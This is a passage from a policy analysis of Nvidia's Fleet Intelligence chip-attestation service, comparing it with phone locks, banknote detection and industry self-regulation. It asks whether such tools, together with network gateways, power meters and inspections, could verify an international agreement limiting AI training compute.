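Like phone locks, Fleet Intelligence started as a free, optional tool that links a particular device to an online service. A phone's owner has a reason to keep the lock on because it deters thieves, but a neocloud that plans to divert its chips is both the owner and the company the tool is meant to catch. Turning phone locks on by default protected owners who had never got round to it. The same change to Fleet Intelligence would bring in honest customers who hadn't enabled it, but a smuggler would just turn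 it off.

A phone lock deters theft even if nobody finds the phone, because a locked phone is worth less to a buyer. Fleet Intelligence cannot deter smuggling this way, because a smuggled chip that stops reporting still works and should fetch the same price. The operating licences that Representative Foster proposes would be closer to a phone lock, but would bring back the dangers of letting someone else switch off a data centre.

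Banknote detection is a better match for the case of a dishonest customer, because the person using the copier may be the counterfeiter. The central banks therefore asked manufacturers, not users, to adopt the system. Nvidia could likewise build location checks into its firmware. However, a copier only has to recognise a pattern on the paper and does not have to report anyone. A chip needs outside signals to determine which country it is in, and someone has to receive the result. That makes the commercial risk much greater for Nvidia than it was for Adobe, as the Chinese inquiry into the H20 showed.

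The chemical programme is the closest warning for Nvidia's new requirement. A neocloud could install the agent and enter false coordinates, much as a chemical company could adopt the codes without cutting its emissions. Outside auditors might not help if they checked only that the agent was running. They would need to physically locate the chips.

Researchers could show that Responsible Care was weak because the law made members and non-members report their emissions in the same way. There is no comparable public record of where AI chips are. To find out whether Nvidia's requirement reduces diversion, BIS could inspect random samples of chips sold to neoclouds and to buyers outside the requirement, ideally starting before the neoclouds enrol. Without that comparison, a fall in smuggling might be due to the new export rules or to prosecutions, just as police patrols may explain part of the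 fall in phone theft.

Nvidia has a stronger sanction than the chemical association had. It can stop supplying a customer, as it says it did with Megaspeed, whereas competition law limited how far chemical companies could punish one another. But Nvidia loses revenue when it refuses a sale, so it has a reason to give a large customer the benefit of the doubt.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that earlier research credited with reducing the risk of accidents at American nuclear plants. The institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the government's nuclear regulator, which carried out inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. BIS could play a similar role for chips, but Nvidia would need to tell it about failed checks and missing reports, which Nvidia has not said it will do.

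## Could these tools verify an international agreement on AI?

Nvidia's current tools could not verify an agreement between rival states. They cover only the chips that customers enrol, reveal little about what those chips compute, and depend on an American company that also helps customers satisfy BIS. With changes, the same signing keys and timing methods could supply useful evidence about the chips a state has declared, but verifiers would need other kinds of evidence to check whether it has declared all of them.

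### How a treaty differs from export enforcement

Export enforcement can work with imperfect evidence. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check that makes evasion more expensive is worth having, even if a determined smuggler can get round it. BIS can also refuse a licence when it has doubts, whether or not the customer agrees with them.

Rival states cannot impose terms on each other in this way. Each must give the other evidence it could not have forged, even though it controls its own data centres and could order its companies to help it deceive. Each also wants evidence about all the relevant chips, because a state that keeps to the rules while the other cheats could fall behind. Neither will expose its models, data or military work to provide that evidence. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem the transparency-security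 trade-off. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could largely avoid it by making claims credible without revealing secrets.

A simple agreement shows what the evidence would have to establish. Suppose two states promise to declare every cluster of at least 1,000 AI chips, and not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations. One state is home to Nvidia. The other uses Nvidia chips but also makes its own, as China does. Both may still run existing models and train smaller ones. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which is roughly realistic for an H100, then:

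seconds needed to reach the limit = 10²⁶ ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

A fleet of 1,000,000 chips would reach the limit in about three days, and 10,000 chips would reach it in nine and a half months. A single cluster of 1,000 chips would take almost eight years, so the agreement doesn't cover smaller clusters. But 30 clusters of 1,000 would need only about three months if a state could make them work together efficiently. To be safe, Harack and colleagues assume that training across several sites will become practical with little loss of efficiency.

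### How researchers have divided the problem

Shavit made an influential early proposal in 2023. As Ansari describes it, firmware on the chips would periodically save a snapshot of the model being trained and compute its hash, a short code that changes if the data changes. Inspectors would later collect these records from a sample of chips. The developer would have to provide a training history that matched the records, and the two sides would check it on a computer cluster they both trusted. Shavit acknowledged that nobody had yet developed a secure and efficient way to do this check.

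Scher and Thiergart first published *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* in November 2024. They looked at three tasks: locating chips, confirming that known chips were not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that model evaluation results were genuine.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, developed the most detailed framework, drawing on 18 interviews with experts. It divides verification into four questions:

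- Did the declared clusters do the work that their owners say they did?
- Did that work comply with the rules?
- Did the declared clusters also do any undeclared work?
- Does the state have any undeclared clusters?

A state that wants to cheat will do so on the question where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of catching a violation under the first three questions but only 20 per cent under the fourth, their chance of catching a careful cheat is about 20 per cent.

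Baker and colleagues therefore propose six largely independent layers of evidence. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices that either tap the network or measure physical signs such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Nvidia's attestation belongs to the first layer, and location checks based on signal delay also depend on that layer.

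Researchers have paid too little attention to finding hidden facilities. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that they concentrated on controlling facilities that were already monitored. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden facilities to fail first as dangerous AI systems come to need fewer chips.

### Six requirements for the vendor tools

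The sample agreement requires more of Nvidia's tools than export enforcement does. The table covers Fleet Intelligence and the location check based on signal delay, which Nvidia may not yet have added to the service.

| Requirement | Do the tools meet it now? | Could they meet it with changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete coverage | No | No. They could cover every declared Nvidia chip, but not reveal undeclared ones |
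| Authentic data | Partly, for the identity and firmware of newer chips | Possibly, with signed timing and protection against physical tampering |
| Evidence about workloads | No | Possibly, with signed records of the work or separate monitoring devices |
| Confidentiality | Partly. They do not collect models or training data | Yes, if the two states agree on how much detail to share |
| A verifier both sides trust | No | Possibly, if each state runs its own and can inspect the firmware |
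| Continued operation after a withdrawal | No | Yes if the company withdraws, but not if a state does |

### Complete coverage

Suppose one of the states declares 1,000,000 chips. Of these, 600,000 support attestation, and their owners have enrolled 500,000 chips in Fleet Intelligence.

If all 500,000 enrolled chips support attestation and pass, the service attests to the identity and firmware of 50 per cent of the declared total. That is the best case, because owners can also enrol older chips that the service does not attest. If the enrolled chips include all 400,000 without attestation, the service can attest only the other 100,000, or 10 per cent of the declared total. Judging from the enrolment figure alone, the attestable share could therefore be anywhere from 10 to 50 per cent.

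Even in the best case, half the declared chips are outside the system. Those 500,000 chips could reach the training limit in about six days.

The share of all the state's chips is impossible to work out from these figures:

share vouched for = attested chips ÷ (declared chips + undeclared chips)

If a state declares 1,000,000 chips and 500,000 of them are attested, the attested share of all its chips is 50 per cent if it has no undeclared chips, 40 per cent if it has 250,000, and 25 per cent if it has 1,000,000. Nvidia's dashboard would look the same in all three cases, because undeclared chips send it no data. Enrolling and attesting every declared chip would not solve this, because the number of undeclared chips would still be unknown.

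Inspectors could fill much of the gap among declared chips by checking a random sample. If 1 per cent of the chips on a list are missing, a sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. But the inspectors would be sampling from the state's own list, so they could never pick a chip the state had left off.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has made this mistake. Avellar and Grunewald note that its early reliance on inspecting particular facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency now considers a much wider range of information about each country. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), it also takes environmental samples, which can contain traces of undeclared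 nuclear work. A hidden data centre gives off heat and draws power but leaves no comparable trace for an inspector to collect.

To estimate how many chips are undeclared, a state would need a separate count of how many exist. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to show how much can be learned from public information. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and about 3.36 million to other owners, including some it could not identify. Epoch had located the facilities for only 15 per cent of all the chips, but it had searched just for large facilities.

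Satellites can find more, but Koopmanschap and Barten warn that they may become unreliable for sites below about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. In the sample agreement, a hidden site of that size, only 1 per cent as large as the declared fleet, could exceed the training limit in less than ten months.

New chips are easier to count than old ones because few factories can make them. An agreement could track each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, which would stop any hidden stock from growing. This would not reveal chips that a state had hidden before the agreement began, which are the main reason other states would need intelligence agencies and whistleblowers as well as Nvidia's software.

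### Chips from Huawei and other makers

Fleet Intelligence monitors Nvidia's GPUs, so in the example every chip made by Huawei, AMD or Google would lack Nvidia's attestation. The American side would have to declare Google's own AI chips, and the other side its Huawei chips.

Huawei could probably offer something similar. Baker and colleagues list it among the companies that have built or announced a version of confidential computing, which relies on attestation. But the United States would have to trust Huawei's keys and its list of approved firmware, as China would have to trust Nvidia's. A common format for the evidence would make the two systems easier to compare but would not solve the problem of trust.

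Partial coverage also weakens the checks on the chips that are covered. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a violator could do prohibited research on a small secret cluster, then apply the findings to a large training run on monitored chips. Inspectors who saw only the monitored chips might find nothing wrong with that run.

### Authentic data and the dispute over chip security

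A chip's signed report does not cover how busy the chip has been, so Fleet Intelligence gets that information from software on the server. A government that wanted to hide a training run could alter that software, whose code is public, to report busy chips as idle. It could also falsify the site coordinates, which customers enter themselves.

Changes to the agent could let the chip sign more of this data. It is harder to say whether a signature from a chip in a rival's possession deserves much trust, and researchers disagree about this.

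Baker and colleagues think the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust enough to verify an international agreement. They point out that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security module that had a high security certification. In 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. Nvidia's GPUs lacked a dedicated security component, and the company had no bug bounty programme. Some hardware flaws cannot be fixed after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each, for example, would cost $120 billion.

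Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about existing features. One of their two main approaches uses confidential computing on current chips, which they think could allow a rapid start. They are much less hopeful about adding new verification features to chips, partly because nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that does not need a processor both sides trust. It cites a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance about a chip's design and manufacture against a highly capable adversary. Ansari sets a lower standard, arguing that treaty hardware should reveal tampering, as IAEA equipment does, but need not prevent it completely.

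These positions are closer than they seem. Harack and colleagues would combine confidential computing with inspections by both states, continuous monitoring of the hardware, and a neutral data centre for the sensitive checks. Fleet Intelligence, by contrast, relies on a signature from a chip that nobody has inspected. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, but they accept that existing features might prove secure enough. Their caution still seems the better starting point, because one undiscovered flaw could undermine every chip of the same model at once.

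### Evidence about workloads

A chip's location does not show whether it helped train a prohibited model. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence also offers measurements of memory bandwidth and utilisation, which may give some indication of the type of work, but a chip running at full load could be training a new model or answering questions with an old one.

Software can sometimes distinguish AI training from other workloads. Ansari cites classifiers that identified training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, using measurements such as power consumption and network traffic. The operators in those tests were not trying to deceive anyone, and nobody has systematically tested the method on disguised workloads. Even a perfect classifier would only identify training, which the sample agreement allows below 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors would also have to add up the operations in each run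 and check that nobody had split one large run into several smaller ones.

Signed workload records would be better evidence. Baker and colleagues describe chips that could certify which code and data produced a particular model, and a limited version already exists. But an operator could withhold the certificate for a prohibited run. Preventing this would require firmware that recorded every run and that the operator could not replace.

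Nvidia's current service falls short of this. Its installation guide, *RPM Installation*, says that Fleet Intelligence's attestation applies to systems that are not in confidential computing mode, so it does not cover the mode that could protect a workload during a treaty check. Large training runs use thousands of chips, but Ansari reported in April 2026 that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support work spread over several. Nvidia had suggested that a later generation would.

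### Confidentiality

Fleet Intelligence protects secrets fairly well because it doesn't collect models or training data. But a rival state could use its records of sites and chip activity to choose military targets or estimate how quickly the other state was developing AI.

States have accepted similar risks before. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker and colleagues also consider chip ownership much less sensitive than the models running on the chips.

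The level of detail matters more. Harack and colleagues cite evidence that someone who measures a GPU's power use 1,000 times a second can extract data from the model it is running, even with confidential computing turned on. Totals over longer periods do not pose the same risk. Fleet Intelligence's default of one health report a minute is far less revealing, so the two states could probably agree on a safe reporting rate. They would still need to decide who receives the reports, which now go to Nvidia's cloud platform.

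### A verifier both sides trust

Nvidia is a poor choice of verifier for an agreement with China. It designs the chips, judges the reports they produce, and offers Fleet Intelligence as evidence for BIS audits. In November 2026 it announced a national security team, whose members have government experience, to work with the US intelligence community. These steps may be sensible for an American exporter, but they give China, which had already summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, further reason to reject Nvidia's findings.

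Each state could instead run its own verifier to check the chips' signed reports. If the results differed, they would know that one of the verifiers was faulty or rigged. Nvidia has already made part of this possible by publishing its attestation toolkit as open-source software, according to its documentation for the NVIDIA Attestation SDK.

Two verifiers can confirm that a chip is running firmware that Nvidia released, but they cannot show that the firmware is harmless. Both states would need to read the source code to check that, and confirm that it produces the version on the chips. They would also need some control over updates, because Nvidia could otherwise release new firmware that changed what the chips reported.

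Chips normally accept firmware approved by their manufacturer. Baker and colleagues suggest it may be possible to transfer this authority to a chosen verifier by revoking the old keys. If one state held the new key, the other would object, so the chips would probably have to require approval from both. That would protect each state from a secret change by the other, but also let either block an urgent security fix.

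Joint development could make verification arrangements easier to accept. Harack and colleagues note that American and Soviet technical teams worked together on nuclear verification during the Cold War. They also favour publishing designs and paying outsiders to find flaws, since even two very capable governments may miss some.

### If a state or the company withdraws

Fleet Intelligence depends on a service that Nvidia can shut down, or that the US government could order it to shut down. The chips would keep working, but the reports and verdicts would stop. A treaty could reduce this risk by giving each state a copy of the verifier, the certificates and the approved firmware list. Checks on existing chips could then continue without Nvidia. These checks would become less useful as new chips and firmware appeared, unless someone else took over Nvidia's role.

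If a state orders its data centres to disconnect, a reporting tool stops working and can at most make the withdrawal obvious. Baker and colleagues suggest that the other side could then ask for an explanation, investigate, demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown, and finally impose penalties. Agreeing on these steps beforehand would help prevent an accidental outage, such as a broken network cable, from starting a diplomatic crisis.

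Chips that needed regular licences would put more pressure on a state to stay in the agreement, but they would also let a rival shut down that state's data centres. Baker and colleagues propose a compromise in which a state issues licences to its own chips, using a small number of approved machines whose communications the rival can monitor. The rival would see how many chips were receiving licences but could not block the licences.

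### Timing servers run by both sides

If Nvidia ran all the landmark servers used to time a chip's replies, China would have to trust Nvidia's measurements, so each state should run its own. One honest landmark is enough to set a maximum distance between itself and the chip, so neither state would have to trust the other's measurements.

Some of these servers would need to be on the other state's territory to produce useful results. The host would want to make sure they contained no surveillance equipment, and the owner would want to know that nobody had moved or altered them. Sealed enclosures and joint inspections could help with both concerns.

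Locating chips by signal delay would also have a smaller role in a treaty than in export control. BIS mainly needs to know whether a chip has crossed a border, while the states in the example need to know whether it is inside a particular monitored building. With 100 km of uncertainty for each millisecond of delay, the method could not distinguish a declared data centre from a secret one in the next town.

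### Network and power monitoring

Monitoring devices outside the chips could provide the evidence about workloads that Fleet Intelligence lacks. They could also cover Nvidia and Huawei chips in the same way. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that would work roughly as follows:

1. All data entering or leaving a cluster passes through the gateway.
2. The gateway rewrites parts of each message that could carry hidden signals, and controls its timing for the same reason.
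3. It computes a hash of the data and sends only the hash to the other state. The cluster's owner can watch that connection to make sure nothing else gets out.
4. The owner stores the original data.
5. The other state later chooses some of the hashes, and the owner must supply the matching data to a secure facility. The facility tests the data for compliance without showing it to the other state.

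A fairly small number of checks can be enough. If the owner has misreported 0.1 per cent of its records, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

The gateway monitors only the cluster's outside connections. It would not directly stop a secret training run inside the cluster, but it would make the finished model very hard to send out over the network. Somebody would still have to guard against hidden cables, radio links and people carrying out storage drives. The design is not meant to find undeclared clusters.

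Power meters offer a different check. The inspecting state would estimate how much electricity the declared work should use and compare this with the measured total. A large excess could mean that the chips were also doing undeclared work.

The value of this check depends on its accuracy. In a fleet of 1,000,000 chips, a 5 per cent margin of error could hide the work of 50,000 chips, enough to break the training limit in about two months. With a 1 per cent margin, breaking the limit would take nine and a half months. Baker and colleagues therefore think that monitoring from outside suits agreements that can tolerate a small amount of unexplained computing.

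It is uncertain how soon such devices could be ready. Harack and colleagues think separate verification hardware might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and deploy. In 2025, however, they judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but probably could within a few years if they made a serious effort. Building the devices may be easier than interpreting their measurements, for which Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems.

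### On-site inspection

Inspectors can check things that no remote tool can, such as whether a building contains extra rooms or unlisted network connections. They can also be deceived. According to the Supermicro indictment, which Avellar and Grunewald describe, the defendants filled a site with dummy servers carrying copied labels and serial numbers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

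Attestation would be valuable during on-site inspections. An inspector could choose a server at random, have it switched on, and ask its chips to sign a newly generated number. A dummy server could not do this. The inspector would also know which room the chips were in, which neither the signature nor the response time could establish alone.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest another method for export controls. BIS would name a chip at random, and its owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy or trade office. Two rival states could use a jointly run office instead. This method would cost less than visiting every site, but a state might refuse to hand over chips from a military data centre.

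### Useful experience or the wrong verifier

Commercial use could plausibly make a later agreement easier. Avellar and Grunewald see export controls as a chance to test verification methods while they serve an immediate purpose. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes, including voluntary ones run by companies, followed by organised attempts to defeat the systems. Fleet Intelligence could show how often honest chips fail attestation, how long servers stay offline, and whether operators can keep the agent running across large fleets. Negotiators would need this information to decide when a missing report should lead to an inspection.

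Petrie and colleagues describe a possible route in which governments would first require secure chips for their own purposes and could later use the installed systems to verify an international limit. They acknowledge as a serious difficulty that the chips would have been made without international scrutiny. A rival asked to trust the chips years later could not observe how they had been made.

The opposing argument is that widespread use could entrench a verifier that one side will never accept. Data centres might build their procedures around Nvidia's agent, and BIS might base its rules on Nvidia's reports. American negotiators would then have a strong incentive to offer the existing system, because replacing it would be slow and expensive. China could respond by moving more of its computing to Huawei chips with a separate system. Each state would then have good information about its own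 chips but little evidence that would convince the other.

Nobody can yet say which effect will be larger, but they apply to different parts of the system. Lessons about failure rates, signing times and network delays would be useful whoever ran the verifier, unlike reports that only Nvidia can interpret. Nvidia could make its experience more useful for a treaty by publishing failure rates and letting independent organisations run a second verifier on the same chips. If the results stay inside its cloud service, Chinese negotiators would have only Nvidia's word that the system had worked.
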